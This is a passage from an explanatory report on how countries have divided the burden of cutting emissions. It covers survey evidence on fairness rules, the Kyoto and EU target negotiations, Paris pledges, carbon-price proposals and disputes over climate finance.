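The American results fit this pattern less well. Respondents expected the United States to favour equal percentage cuts, which matches its complaint that the Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries. But equal cuts are only the third-cheapest of the four rules for the United States. Ability to pay is the cheapest, and respondents expected the least American support for it. These two rules differ by only about $3 billion a year, whereas equal allowances per person would cost the United States about $120 billion. Cost therefore gives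 the United States a strong reason to oppose equal allowances but little reason to choose among the other rules.

For ability to pay to cost the United States little, poorer countries must also grow as fast as projected. The American share of world income was 21% in 2002 and was forecast to fall to 19% in 2020. A government that doubted the forecast, or thought mainly about the next few years, would have expected to pay more.

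The G77 and China would make money from equal allowances per person, yet respondents expected them to give slightly more support to ability to pay. Lange and colleagues suggest that the bloc was too varied to have a single interest. China and India expected rapid growth, which would raise their bills under ability to pay, but many other members did not. Respondents from outside the bloc also account for part of the result, since 75% of those from the EU expected the bloc to support ability to pay, compared with 55% of those from the bloc itself. Support for polluter pays makes more sense if respondents were thinking of past emissions, because counting emissions since 1860 lowers the bloc's cost from 0.055% to 0.030% of its income.

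After allowing for respondents' backgrounds, Lange and colleagues found that the more a rule cost the EU, Russia or the United States, the less respondents expected that party to support it. The researchers could not establish such a link for the G77 and China. The results for the EU, Russia and the United States may depend heavily on one rule, equal allowances per person, which cost each of them at least five times as much as any other rule.

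These figures also describe what people believed about governments' positions, and hardly any of the respondents were American or Russian. A respondent who assumed that governments are selfish could have guessed a country's position by working out what would suit it, so the match between costs and positions may partly reflect the respondents' cynicism.

Respondents were more likely to see self-interest in other governments' positions than in those of their own. Among respondents from the EU, 97% thought that self-interest played an important part in the position of the G77 and China, compared with 75% of respondents from those countries. For the EU's position, the figures were 52% among respondents from the EU and 71% among those from the G77 and China. Overall, far more respondents saw self-interest in the American position (94%) than in the European one (63%), even though the EU's expected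 positions followed its costs more closely than the American ones did.

### What a fairness argument is worth

Lange, Löschel and colleagues, in *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier version of the study, modelled how such arguments might affect a deal. In standard bargaining theory, what each side gets depends on its power, which might come from being able to wait longer. The model adds the pull of any rule that people accept as fair. The parties settle where this sum is the same for each of them:

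power ÷ share + weight of the rule × (share under the rule − share)

If the two people splitting the $30 each have a power of 1 and neither makes a fairness argument, they get $15 each. If the person who started with nothing argues for the division that would give her $20, and her argument has a weight of 4, she gets about $17.50. If the other person replies that they should split the $30 equally, and his argument has the same weight, she gets about $16.70. That is less than she asked for, but her argument still gains her about $1.70, and his reply saves him about $0.80.

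When more than two parties are negotiating, a party can benefit from supporting a rule that disadvantages it if the rule disadvantages its most powerful rivals more. This may explain why respondents thought the EU strongly supported exempting poor countries from any emissions cuts until they reached a certain income. The exemption would have cost the EU money, but it would have cost the United States and Russia much more.

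### Letting delegates combine the rules

A mixture of rules might suit everyone even if no single rule does. Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021), in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, tested this idea by letting people who had been on national delegations to the 2010 and 2011 climate conferences divide 100% among seven rules and an eighth option for anything else they wanted to suggest. The seven included two versions of polluter pays, one using current emissions and the other average emissions since 1990. Two similar rules based each country's share on the emissions from making the goods it consumes, including imports. The analysis covers 329 delegates from 112 countries, but none from India.

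Fewer than 3% of the delegates put all their weight on one rule, and more than 80% gave some weight to at least half of the rules. The table gives the average weights for five of them.

| Average weight (%) | EU | Other mostly rich countries | Brazil, China and South Africa | Small island states | Other developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allowances per person | 20.3 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
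| Grandfathering | 7.2 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| Ability to pay | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| Polluter pays, current emissions | 20.3 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| Polluter pays, emissions since 1990 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 24.7 |

The delegates agreed most closely on how much weight to give ability to pay, where the highest and lowest group averages are less than four percentage points apart. Kesternich and colleagues contrast this with the polluter-pays rule based on current emissions. Delegates from countries with Kyoto limits gave that rule more weight than the rest did, and delegates from Brazil, China and South Africa gave it less weight than those from other developing countries. Emissions in these emerging economies were growing fast, so they had the most to lose from the rule. The gap is wider still when the rule counts emissions since 1990, at almost 13 percentage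 points between developing countries and rich countries outside the EU.

The most surprising result is that delegates from rich countries gave equal allowances per person about twice as much weight as delegates from poor countries did. Kesternich and colleagues point out that emissions per person had been rising in many developing countries and falling in parts of Europe. As the gap narrows, poor countries have less to gain from equal shares and may do better under rules based on income or past emissions.

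The agreement on ability to pay may be weaker than it looks. Every group gave the rule an average weight close to 12.5%, which is what each of the eight options would get if a delegate spread the weight evenly. The delegates may simply have found the rule tolerable. Still, few objected to it. Only 14% gave it no weight, whereas more than a quarter gave none to grandfathering, and more than a quarter gave none to equal allowances per person.

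A delegate also gives up nothing by filling in a questionnaire. In a negotiation, countries would start fighting over the weight given to each rule. Suppose Alta wants grandfathering, Boran wants to divide the cut by past emissions and Cira wants equal allowances per person. Their preferred allowances add up to 4,050 million tonnes, far above the cap of 2,500 million. If they give each rule a third of the weight, Alta gets 333 million tonnes, Boran 1,483 million and Cira 683 million. The total now fits under the cap, but Alta has less than half of what it wanted. If Alta shifted ten percentage points of weight from past emissions to grandfathering, it would gain 75 million tonnes, 65 million of them from Boran.

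The delegates also disagreed about how much global emissions should fall. In an earlier version of the study, *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules among Heterogeneous Parties*, Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2014) report that EU delegates wanted an average cut of 60% from 1990 levels by 2050, while delegates from emerging economies wanted a cut of about 10%.

### What the public would accept

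Citizens might be more generous than their governments, because they do not have to win a negotiation. *A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 909 Americans and 1,264 people in four Chinese cities in late 2009. Respondents chose several times between two options, each combining one of four rules for sharing the cost of a 60% cut in global emissions with a cost to their own household. They also saw how much each rule would charge different groups of countries. Carlsson and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much a household would pay each year for a particular rule, compared with the average of all four.

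| Rule | Cost share of the group with the United States | Value to American households | Cost share of the group with China | Value to Chinese households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 42% | $22 | 40% | −$154 |
| Income | 47% | $9 | 29% | $90 |
| Equal right to emit per person | 55% | −$22 | 38% | −$78 |
| Past emissions | 67% | −$9 | 18% | $141 |

The less a rule would cost China, the higher the Chinese respondents ranked it. The Americans nearly followed the same pattern with costs to the United States, but they liked equal rights per person even less than the rule based on past emissions, which would cost their country more. Ability to pay came second in both countries. Because the cost to the household varied separately from the rule, these preferences can't simply reflect a wish to lower one's own costs. Respondents seem to have wanted a rule that favoured their country,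 or to have thought their country deserved one.

The Chinese respondents also cared more about which rule was chosen. Their households would pay almost $300 a year more for their favourite rule than for their least favourite, compared with $44 for American households. Chinese households would pay only about $100 a year for the 60% cut itself. The ranking is clear, although the choices were hypothetical and some respondents may have doubted that their government could collect the money.

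In a similar experiment, by contrast, about 400 Swedes preferred equal emissions per person although it would have cost them more, according to a review by Kesternich and colleagues. Hiding the names of the countries made no significant difference, so loyalty to their own country does not seem to have driven their answers.

More recent surveys also find considerable willingness to share. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) used answers from 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries. Dividing a global carbon budget by population was the most popular option, and grandfathering the least popular in every country. Among people who were not indifferent, at least 84% in each country supported shares by population.

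A principle is easier to support when its costs aren't mentioned. The same survey also asked about a global carbon tax that would fund an equal basic income for everyone in the world, and told people how much their expenses would rise. In high-income countries, support for this tax was 28 percentage points lower than support for a global carbon budget with tradable national shares, which the survey described without mentioning costs.

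In 2023 Fabre and colleagues asked 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries about a plan to sell companies a limited number of emission permits and divide the revenue equally among all the world's adults. The researchers explained that the average person in a rich country would lose money, but 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans still supported the plan.

The surveys also tested whether this support was sincere. Some respondents only had to state how many policies on a list they supported, so they didn't have to admit to opposing this one. Their answers implied almost the same support as the direct question. When respondents were told that their head of state's office would receive the results of a petition, European support fell by seven points to 69%, and American support hardly changed. But in one of the American surveys, support was 11 points lower among people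 who first read six arguments against the plan and three in favour, so a real campaign could easily remove the American majority.

People can also support a policy without caring much about it. Fabre and colleagues gave people 100 points to divide among six policies, an average of about 17 per policy. The plan received 23 points in Germany and 15 in the United States. An American politician could conclude that most voters would accept the plan but few would reward anyone for pursuing it. In a separate test, though, adding the plan to a progressive candidate's platform did not significantly reduce the candidate's support.

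These results are compatible with those of Carlsson and colleagues. An American may well approve of equal shares when asked about them alone, but may still prefer a rule that costs the United States less when asked to choose between the two. Climate talks resemble the second question, because every proposal has rivals. The surveys are also more than a decade apart, and attitudes have changed. When Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues repeated their survey in 2019, people in the United States, China and Sweden were willing to pay more for cutting emissions than ten years earlier (*The Climate Decade*, 2021).

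Citizens of rich countries and their delegates both seem more willing to share than their governments. European delegates gave equal allowances per person as much weight as any other rule, although respondents in the earlier survey had thought the EU would support that rule least. Carlsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which climate negotiators from all regions disliked unequal outcomes to a similar degree. The larger gap may therefore be between what people on both sides think is fair and what a government instructs its delegation to defend.

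Fabre and colleagues offer several possible reasons for that gap. Politicians may not know how much support there is, or may expect a key country such as the United States to refuse. Wealthy people with a stake in preventing redistribution may also influence the debate. The researchers have not tested these explanations. In a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Encouraging findings on public acceptance of global climate policy*, Fabre says the role of interest groups is still unclear. Low expectations may also reduce support. Fabre (2025) found in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* that people supported global policies more when they thought them likely to happen.

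### Sincere belief or bargaining tactic

A negotiator may deliberately choose a fairness argument because it helps her country. Or she may sincerely believe that the rule that suits her country is the fairest, without noticing how far its interests have shaped her judgement. Psychologists call the second a self-serving bias. Lange and colleagues cite some experiments that found this bias and others that found little of it. Their own survey can't distinguish between the two explanations, because either would produce the same match between costs and positions.

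The Chinese and American answers suggest that much of the bias is sincere, since people had little to gain from bluffing in a survey. Governments may still use such beliefs tactically. Carlsson and colleagues note that sincere bias and tactical use reinforce each other in climate policy, because a negotiator can make a self-interested argument more convincingly if she and the public at home believe it.

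The difference matters when someone proposes a compromise. Suppose the person who already has $10 demands half of the $30, and the other offers him $12.50. If his fairness argument was only a tactic, he will take the money once he is convinced he can't get more. If he believes half is rightfully his, he may feel cheated of $2.50 and refuse, even though he then gets nothing. The anger over the Danish draft at Copenhagen looks more like the second case, at least in part.

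When a party defends a formula for tactical reasons, others can bargain by offering it money or a later deadline in return for accepting a less favourable formula. Published cost estimates also help, because they make it harder to present a self-interested demand as a matter of principle.

Sincere bias is harder to bargain away, and more information may not reduce it. In the United States, respondents with a university degree valued the rule that favoured their country at $34 a year, twice as much as those without a degree. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the graduates may have better understood what the numbers meant. Governments would find it hard to choose a formula without knowing whom it will favour, because they already know their populations, incomes and past emissions. They are less certain about future growth, so they may find it easier to agree that any country must do more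 once it passes a certain income.

Combining rules can also help when the beliefs are sincere, because each government can show its citizens that the result includes their principle. Ability to pay is the most promising single rule, because it came second in both China and the United States and few delegates rejected it. But governments would still have to decide how much income to exempt.

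## How emission targets were actually agreed

Governments have agreed on national emission targets several times without first agreeing on a burden-sharing formula. At Kyoto in 1997 they collected proposals for a formula, failed to choose between them and bargained over the targets directly.

### The criteria proposed for Kyoto

When the Kyoto talks began, most governments wanted every industrialised country to cut its emissions by the same percentage. The European Union, the United States, the G77 and the small island states all took this view. A smaller group wanted targets to vary with national circumstances, and Depledge records the criteria they proposed.

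| Proposal from | Who would get an easier target |
|---|---|
| Australia | Countries with fast-growing populations and incomes, exports that depend on fossil fuels, and low emissions per unit of national income |
| Norway and Iceland | Countries with low emissions per person and per unit of national income, low incomes and a large share of renewable energy |
| Switzerland, and at first France | Countries with low emissions per person |
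| Japan | Any country, since each could choose between a target based on emissions per person and one based on total emissions |
| Brazil | Countries that had added least to the greenhouse gases in the air |
| Hungary and others | No particular group: all would hold their emissions steady and then pledge further cuts of their own choosing |

Most of these proposals suited the countries that made them. Australia had a growing population and exported a lot of coal. Norway and Iceland already got nearly all their electricity from renewable sources, so they had few cheap cuts left. Switzerland's emissions per person were low for a rich country.

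The criteria also conflicted. Australia, a rich country with high emissions per person, a growing population and large coal exports, would have received a lenient target under its own proposal and a severe one under Switzerland's. To merge the two proposals, the negotiators would have had to agree on how much weight to give each criterion.

In the summer of 1997 the supporters of a uniform cut merged their proposals into a single text. The supporters of varied targets could not, so the negotiating document listed their proposals one after another. In October the Swiss delegation brought this second group together to write a common text. It kept all the criteria from their proposals and said that they should be "taken into account, as appropriate, in the case of each Party". Fourteen governments sent in data on the criteria, but the list gave no weights, so no one could calculate a target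 from it. The Swiss tried again at Kyoto, but the list stayed the same.

Estrada, the chairman, had expected this. During the summer session he told colleagues that he could imagine varying the targets only by letting the parties negotiate their own. He briefly considered having the conference adopt only a total for all industrialised countries and divide it later. The governments he consulted refused, because they would not ratify a treaty without knowing what it required of them.

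### Numbers at the podium

By December, support for a uniform cut had faded. The United States announced on the first day at Kyoto that it could accept different targets if the differences were "carefully bounded". A week later, countries had still not agreed on numbers, and Estrada gave the industrialised ones until three o'clock the next afternoon to send him their targets.

No new offers arrived, so he published his own list. He and the secretariat had based it on earlier pledges and what they had heard about each government's limits, aiming for the largest total cut they could get. The European Union's figure of −8%, for example, was about halfway between its own proposal of −15% and the American proposal to return to 1990 levels. Several delegations then went to see him about their figures. At the final session he left the column of targets blank and invited each country to bring its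 number to the podium, where the secretariat filled it in. Iceland complained that it could not meet its target, but the parties otherwise adopted the list without debate.

| Change from 1990 by 2008–2012 | Chairman's list | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, Switzerland | −8% | −8% |
| United States | −5% | −7% |
| Canada | −5% | −6% |
| Japan | −4.5% | −6% |
| Hungary, Poland | −8% | −6% |
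| Russia, Ukraine | −5% | 0% |
| New Zealand | 0% | 0% |
| Norway | +5% | +1% |
| Australia | +5% | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% | +10% |

Together the targets amounted to a 5.2% cut. Only nine of the 41 parties on the chairman's list ended up with a target different from the one listed, and four of those targets were stricter.

At the podium in Kyoto, each country wrote down a number it was willing to accept. This supports the argument in Depledge (2022), *The “top-down” Kyoto Protocol?*, that it is a caricature to describe Kyoto as a "top-down" treaty that imposed targets on governments, as many writers do. But the governments influenced one another. The United States had proposed no cut, but accepted 7% after seeing what Europe and Japan would do and winning concessions on emissions trading and on which gases to count. Because nearly all the targets used the same base year and five-year period,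 everyone could see who was offering less. The United States never ratified the protocol, so its target never became binding.

The parties also argued about what to call the numbers. A target covering five years amounts to a fixed quantity of emissions, which the United States called a "budget". The G77 and China wanted to avoid any term implying that industrialised countries had a right to emit, when the treaty was supposed to oblige them to emit less. The negotiators considered "emissions allocation" and "defined amount" before they settled on "assigned amount".

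The wording mattered because of the argument over equal shares. If developing countries had accepted the targets as rights, they would have come close to accepting that high emissions in 1990 entitled a country to high emissions later. The compromise protected their position only on paper, because countries could sell part of their assigned amounts, which made a generous target valuable property in practice.

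### How the European Union divided its target

The European Union argued for a uniform cut across industrialised countries while dividing its own target unevenly among its members. In March 1997 it announced that its 15 members would share a joint cut, with national targets ranging from a 30% cut for Luxembourg to a 40% increase for Portugal. Australia responded by proposing the same range for the industrialised countries as a whole. The Europeans replied that their own difficulty in agreeing showed how hard agreement would be for everyone else.

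*European experiences with burden sharing in climate change* (Phylipsen and Blok, 2013) explains how EU members reached their agreement. Phylipsen and Blok designed the calculation behind it for the Dutch government, which held the EU's rotating presidency in the first half of 1997, so they know the process well but have an interest in its reputation.

They began with three complaints that kept blocking the talks. Some countries said they needed more emissions because they had a lot of heavy industry, others because they depended on coal for electricity, and the poorer ones because their living standards still had to catch up. The researchers split each country's emissions into three matching parts and named the method Triptych, after a painting in three panels. It worked as follows:

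1. For power stations, assume that electricity use grows more slowly than forecast, and set limits on coal and oil and a minimum share of renewable energy. Each country's own plans for nuclear power stay as they are.
2. For heavy industry, assume that every country improves its energy efficiency by the same percentage each year.
3. For everything else, including homes, transport and farming, assume that emissions per person converge on the same level by 2030.
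4. Add up the three results to get the national allowance. The country can then cut its emissions wherever it likes.

The third step is contraction and convergence, applied to only part of the economy.

Suppose two states have 10 million people each. The richer state's power stations emit 50 million tonnes, 40 million of them from coal. The poorer state's emit 15 million tonnes, 5 million of them from coal. The rules halve emissions from coal power, cut those from heavy industry by 10% and move all other emissions halfway to 2 tonnes per person.

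| Million tonnes a year | Richer state, before | Richer state, after | Poorer state, before | Poorer state, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 50 | 30 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Heavy industry | 20 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| Everything else | 30 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 35 | 36.5 |

The same rules require the richer state to cut its emissions by 27% and allow the poorer one to increase them by 4%, because their starting points differ.

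The researchers never meant the calculation to replace bargaining. At a workshop in Dublin in September 1996, negotiators put anonymous stickers on charts to show what they thought the EU should offer at Kyoto. To their surprise, they largely agreed on a cut of about 15%, with different targets for different members. At a second workshop, near Utrecht in January 1997, the researchers presented the Triptych results and recalculated them on the spot when someone asked about a special circumstance, such as Ireland's use of peat. The negotiators also wrote down anonymously what they thought each country should contribute, so every government could see what the others expected of it.

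The negotiators then asked the Dutch presidency to propose a division. The Dutch discussed it with each government separately and gave the poorer members slightly more room at the expense of the richer ones. Ministers approved the result in March. Before the workshops, the members' best offers had added up to a cut of 3%. Their new targets added up to 10%, and they left the remaining five points of the 15% offer for later. The 3% and 10% totals are not entirely comparable, because the first covered carbon dioxide alone and the second included two more gases. The 15% offer depended on similar efforts by other rich countries.

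Greece, France and Portugal hardly improved on their first offers. After Kyoto, the members instead had to divide a joint cut of 8% covering six gases. The Dutch government had the Triptych calculation updated, but Britain, which now held the presidency, did not use the calculation. According to Phylipsen and Blok, the new round depended more on which countries seemed to have contributed least in the previous one. The final targets of June 1998 ranged from −28% for Luxembourg to +27% for Portugal, with −21% for Germany, 0% for France and +15% for Spain.

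### Why fifteen states could do it

The EU's members had several advantages over the parties to the UN convention. They met constantly and had a presidency whose job was to propose compromises. They had already agreed that the poorer members should catch up with the richer ones, and they funded this through a Cohesion Fund for countries with incomes below 90% of the EU average. A target that let Portugal's emissions rise therefore fitted an existing policy. Germany could also take on a large cut fairly cheaply, because East German industry had collapsed after reunification in 1990.

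The method did less well elsewhere. Researchers applied versions of Triptych to the whole world and to regions within Canada, Italy, Spain and China, but none of these governments adopted a division based on it. Phylipsen and Blok blame the lack of workshops like the European ones. Where politicians did look at the results, the regions' political power decided the outcome. They also observe that most countries are convinced their circumstances entitle them to more emissions, which leaves no one willing to accept less.

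The EU did later use a simple formula, based on income per person, to set its 2020 targets. Bulgaria, the poorest member, could increase its emissions by 20% from 2005 levels, a country with average income had to cut them by 12%, and the richest had to cut them by 20%. Targets for the other countries fell on straight lines between these points, so a country with an income halfway between Bulgaria's and the average could increase its emissions by 4%. The European Commission had also considered equal emissions per person, equal percentage cuts and equal costs for the last tonne cut. It rejected the first because some countries would have had impossible targets, and the other two because they would have cost poorer members too much.

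The final agreement kept the range from −20% to +20%, but the formula covered only emissions outside the EU's carbon market, such as those from cars, homes and farms. A single European cap covered power stations and heavy industry, which had caused two of the three original disputes. The Commission proposed to divide 90% of the revenue from auctioning allowances under this cap according to each country's emissions in 2005, so this part of the deal still favoured countries that emitted more.

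### From Copenhagen to self-set pledges

No institution like the EU presidency could propose a division for the whole world. At Copenhagen in 2009, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, wrote an accord that asked countries to submit their own targets or plans. These were hard to compare. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, and the European Union offered 20% from 1990 levels. China offered to cut its emissions per unit of national income by 40–45%. China could meet this target and still increase its emissions by 38–50% if its economy grew to two and a half times its size.

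Depledge points out that the conference, despite its reputation as a catastrophe, pioneered nearly everything that later went into the Paris Agreement. In 2015 governments made the Copenhagen method permanent. Countries are supposed to submit a more ambitious pledge every five years. *Climate, Trade, and Equity* (2026), a discussion paper from the American research organisation C2ES, calls the pledges "inherently self-differentiated". Each government decides its own duties, so governments no longer have to agree on how those duties differ.

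Governments also choose which measure to use when they explain why their pledges are fair. In the first round, the European Union pointed out that its emissions per person had fallen from 12 tonnes in 1990 to 9 in 2012. Australia said that it would halve its emissions per person between 2005 and 2030, a measure that suits a country with a high starting point and a growing population. Switzerland noted that it produced only 0.1% of the world's emissions, while India stressed its low emissions per person and the number of its people living in poverty. Governments made much the same arguments before Kyoto, but nobody has to reconcile them any more.

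*The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), from the Dutch government research agency PBL, compares the latest pledges with several ways of calculating fair shares. Only five pledges were compatible with any of the shares for limiting warming to 1.5°C, but almost all were compatible with at least one for 2°C. Like the three invented countries, nearly every government can find a formula under which it is doing enough, although the pledges together fall well short.

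The UN climate secretariat's latest assessment, of October 2026, estimates that current pledges would cut global emissions by 6% from 2019 levels by 2035, while limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The estimate had been 12% a year earlier, as allAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges* (2025) reported, and it fell after the United States left the Paris Agreement. The UN Environment Programme's estimate is higher, at 11–15%, but it measures cuts from 2025 levels, which were above those of 2019.

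Countries' pledges have not become steadily more ambitious. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) found that the latest pledges imply no faster yearly cuts than the previous round. According to PBL, only about 15 countries, with about 1% of global emissions, had also updated their 2030 targets by the end of March 2026. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier.

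More countries have made self-set pledges than took on targets under Kyoto. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the Antalya conference. The draft also credits the Paris Agreement with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C. Some of that improvement must come from the falling price of solar and wind power, which governments would have welcomed without any treaty. The comparison also relies on the more pessimistic forecasts from before 2015.

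### Schelling's case for mutual scrutiny

The economist Thomas Schelling thought governments could divide a burden without using a formula or letting each country choose its own pledge. He had worked on the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2002 that the aid was between 5% and 20% of each recipient's national income. The United States divided the money itself at first, then insisted that the recipients do it.

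Schelling describes the process in *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2005), a later version of that essay. Each government submitted a detailed account of its economy, including its livestock and its rationing of butter and petrol, and explained what it had to import and pay for in dollars. Teams of senior officials then questioned one another for as long as necessary. Each team defended its request, revised it and defended it again, knowing that more for one country meant less for the others.

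"There was never any formula," Schelling writes, although the officials did develop a sense of which criteria were relevant. They nearly agreed. Two people whom everyone trusted, the head of the organisation that ran the process and the representative of Belgium, which was not asking for aid, then proposed a division, and the others promptly accepted it. NATO's members used the same method in 1951–52 to divide the cost of their common defence, with three officials making the final proposal.

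This somewhat resembles the European workshops of 1997, where negotiators also examined one another's circumstances before a trusted party proposed the numbers. Estrada did something similar at Kyoto, with much less scrutiny beforehand. In these cases a calculation or a list of criteria could inform the proposer's judgement, even though nobody had agreed to be bound by it.

Schelling also argued that governments should promise actions instead of results. NATO's members committed to raising troops and buying equipment, which other members could see. A government that promises an emissions level ten years ahead may not know how to reach it, and nobody else can tell until late in the decade whether it will.

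His precedent has limits, some of which he pointed out himself. The Marshall Plan's recipients were dividing a gift, and the donor demanded an agreement. The climate talks have no such donor. About 16 governments took part in the Marshall Plan, compared with nearly 200 in the climate talks, and they had a common adversary in the Soviet Union. NATO's members divided a burden rather than a gift, but they already knew one another from the Marshall Plan, and American aid still gave them a reason to settle.

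By the time of the Copenhagen conference, Schelling sounded less hopeful. Newswise's *Climate Change's Unprecedented International Hurdles* quotes him as saying that he knew of no peacetime precedent for the co-operation that climate change would require. The Paris Agreement has a mild form of mutual scrutiny, in which governments question one another about their progress. But they do this after each country has set its pledge, and a weak pledge does not reduce what anyone else may emit. Other governments therefore have less reason to press for a stronger one than the Marshall Plan's recipients had to challenge an inflated request.

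### One price for everyone

A second proposal is for governments to agree on a single minimum price for carbon instead of dividing emissions (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015, *How to design climate negotiations*). Each country could collect it through a tax or by selling emission permits. *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* (Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft) adds that each country would keep the revenue it raised.

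The preface to Cramton, MacKay and colleagues' *Global Carbon Pricing* (2017) explains the idea with a game. Ten selfish players have $10 each and can pledge any of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the money in the pot and divides it equally among them. Players get back only 20 cents for each dollar they pledge, so each does best by pledging nothing, and all ten finish with $10.

The organisers then change one rule so that everyone pays only as much as the lowest pledge. A player who pledges $10 can't be exploited, because if someone else pledges nothing, nobody pays anything. If all ten pledge $10, the pot of $100 doubles and each finishes with $20. Even selfish players now have a reason to make the highest pledge.

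In this analysis, the Paris Agreement is like the first game. Laboratory experiments partly support the comparison. When people play the first game repeatedly and can see what others contributed, they usually start by contributing something and then contribute less. Governments' pledges have stagnated but not collapsed, perhaps because many climate policies also bring benefits at home, such as cleaner air.

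A common price has an advantage in negotiations. When governments bargain over allowances, each can ask for more for itself and leave the cuts to others. A government that argues for a lower common price is arguing to lower it for everyone, including the countries whose emissions harm it. Weitzman (2015) makes a related point in *Voting on Prices vs. Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly*, which imagines a world assembly that decides by majority vote. Its members could put a price into effect as it stands, but if they voted on total emissions, they would also need a formula for dividing them.

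But the game works this well because its players are identical. If one player gets nothing from the pot, as an oil exporter might gain little from a global carbon price, that player will pledge nothing and reduce everyone's payment to zero. The lowest-pledge rule then has the same weakness as the consensus rule in the climate talks, because the least willing party decides the outcome. The other nine could play without the tenth and still finish with $20 each, but a country left out of a real agreement would benefit from the cooler climate without contributing. William Nordhaus, who also contributed to the book, proposes that willing countries form a club and impose tariffs on those outside it.

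The game also has a referee who makes everyone pay, whereas Schelling saw no prospect of enforcing climate commitments on a country like the United States. A carbon price may be especially hard to monitor, because a government could introduce a carbon tax and quietly lower its fuel taxes, or return the money to the companies that paid it. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, two other contributors to *Global Carbon Pricing*, prefer an international market in emission allowances partly for this reason.

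A common price doesn't avoid the question of shares either. Suppose a common price of $20 a tonne brings the three invented countries down to their cap, with Cira's emissions unchanged. Each country keeps its own revenue, so no money crosses a border, and the result is the same as giving each country exactly as many allowances as it uses. Cira doesn't receive the $11 billion a year it would earn under equal allowances per person, or pay the $7 billion a year it would owe under grandfathering. The common price therefore falls between the two formulas, though no one has argued that this division is fair.

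Before anyone cuts emissions, a charge of $20 a tonne also comes to about 0.5% of national income in both Alta and Cira, although the average Altan is ten times as rich as the average Ciran. In Boran it comes to 0.9%. Governments can return the revenue to the public, but each country still bears the cost of its own cuts. Cira might reasonably refuse to join unless Alta paid it, and the governments would then have to decide how much each rich country should contribute.

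## Who pays: climate funds and the shipping levy

Governments have argued about money as well as emissions since 1992, when the climate convention required the rich countries on its Annex II to help pay for poorer countries' efforts. The talks about this money are the closest climate parallel to sharing the proceeds of AI. A country mostly uses its emission allowance at home, but this money has to move from one government's budget to another's, so negotiators must settle who pays, who receives and how much. No physical limit determines the total, so a government that wants to pay less can argue for a smaller total as well as for a different formula.

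### A promise of $100 billion without shares

Developed countries set the first large total at the Copenhagen conference of 2009, when they promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, from public and private sources. Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, had suggested the figure that summer, and nobody had calculated it from what poorer countries needed. Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, backed it in the last days of the conference, when she also wanted China to open its climate policies to outside scrutiny.

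Governments made the promise jointly and never divided it, so a country that paid little broke no commitment of its own. *Who Should Pay?* (Beynon 2023), a paper for the Center for Global Development, reviews four organisations' formulas for splitting the bill among the Annex II countries. All four put the American share above 40%, but the United States provided an average of 12% between 2016 and 2018.

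The money also came late. By the OECD's count, developed countries mobilised $83 billion in 2020 and first passed $100 billion in 2022. These totals depend on what counts as climate finance. Suppose Alta lends Cira $100 million for a solar plant at slightly below the market rate. Cira has to repay the loan with interest, so the gift in it may be worth only $10 million, but Alta can report the full $100 million. For 2022 the OECD counted $116 billion. The charity Oxfam put the true value at $35 billion at most, because it counts only the gift in each loan and marks down projects that are only partly about climate. In 2015 India's finance ministry answered an OECD estimate of $57 billion a year by saying that the only hard figure available was $2.2 billion. The governments at Copenhagen had not defined climate finance, so nobody could prove any of these counts wrong.

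### The $300 billion goal and the dispute over China

Governments set the next climate finance goal at COP29 in Baku in November 2024. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year. They got a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and a looser call for everyone, including private investors, to work towards the $1.3 trillion. After the president declared the decision adopted, India's delegate objected and called the sum an optical illusion.

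Part of the increase comes from a change in what counts. Development banks such as the World Bank lend money that many governments have put in. Only the share of this lending that came from developed countries' stakes counted toward the old goal, but all of it can count toward the new one, including the share backed by China's capital.

This change also helped negotiators get around the hardest dispute in Baku, which was over who has to contribute. Developed countries wanted China and the rich Gulf states to pay, citing China's growth since 1992. China replied that the treaties put the duty on developed countries alone, and that it already helped other developing countries voluntarily, with 177 billion yuan (about $24 billion) since 2016. The final text encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily and adds that doing so does not change their status. China could therefore pay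 without conceding that it had to, and developed countries could still count some of its money. Beynon and Wickstead (2024), in *Climate Finance*, note that negotiators disagreed about whether the existing treaties oblige countries like China to pay, but that nothing in the treaties prevents it.

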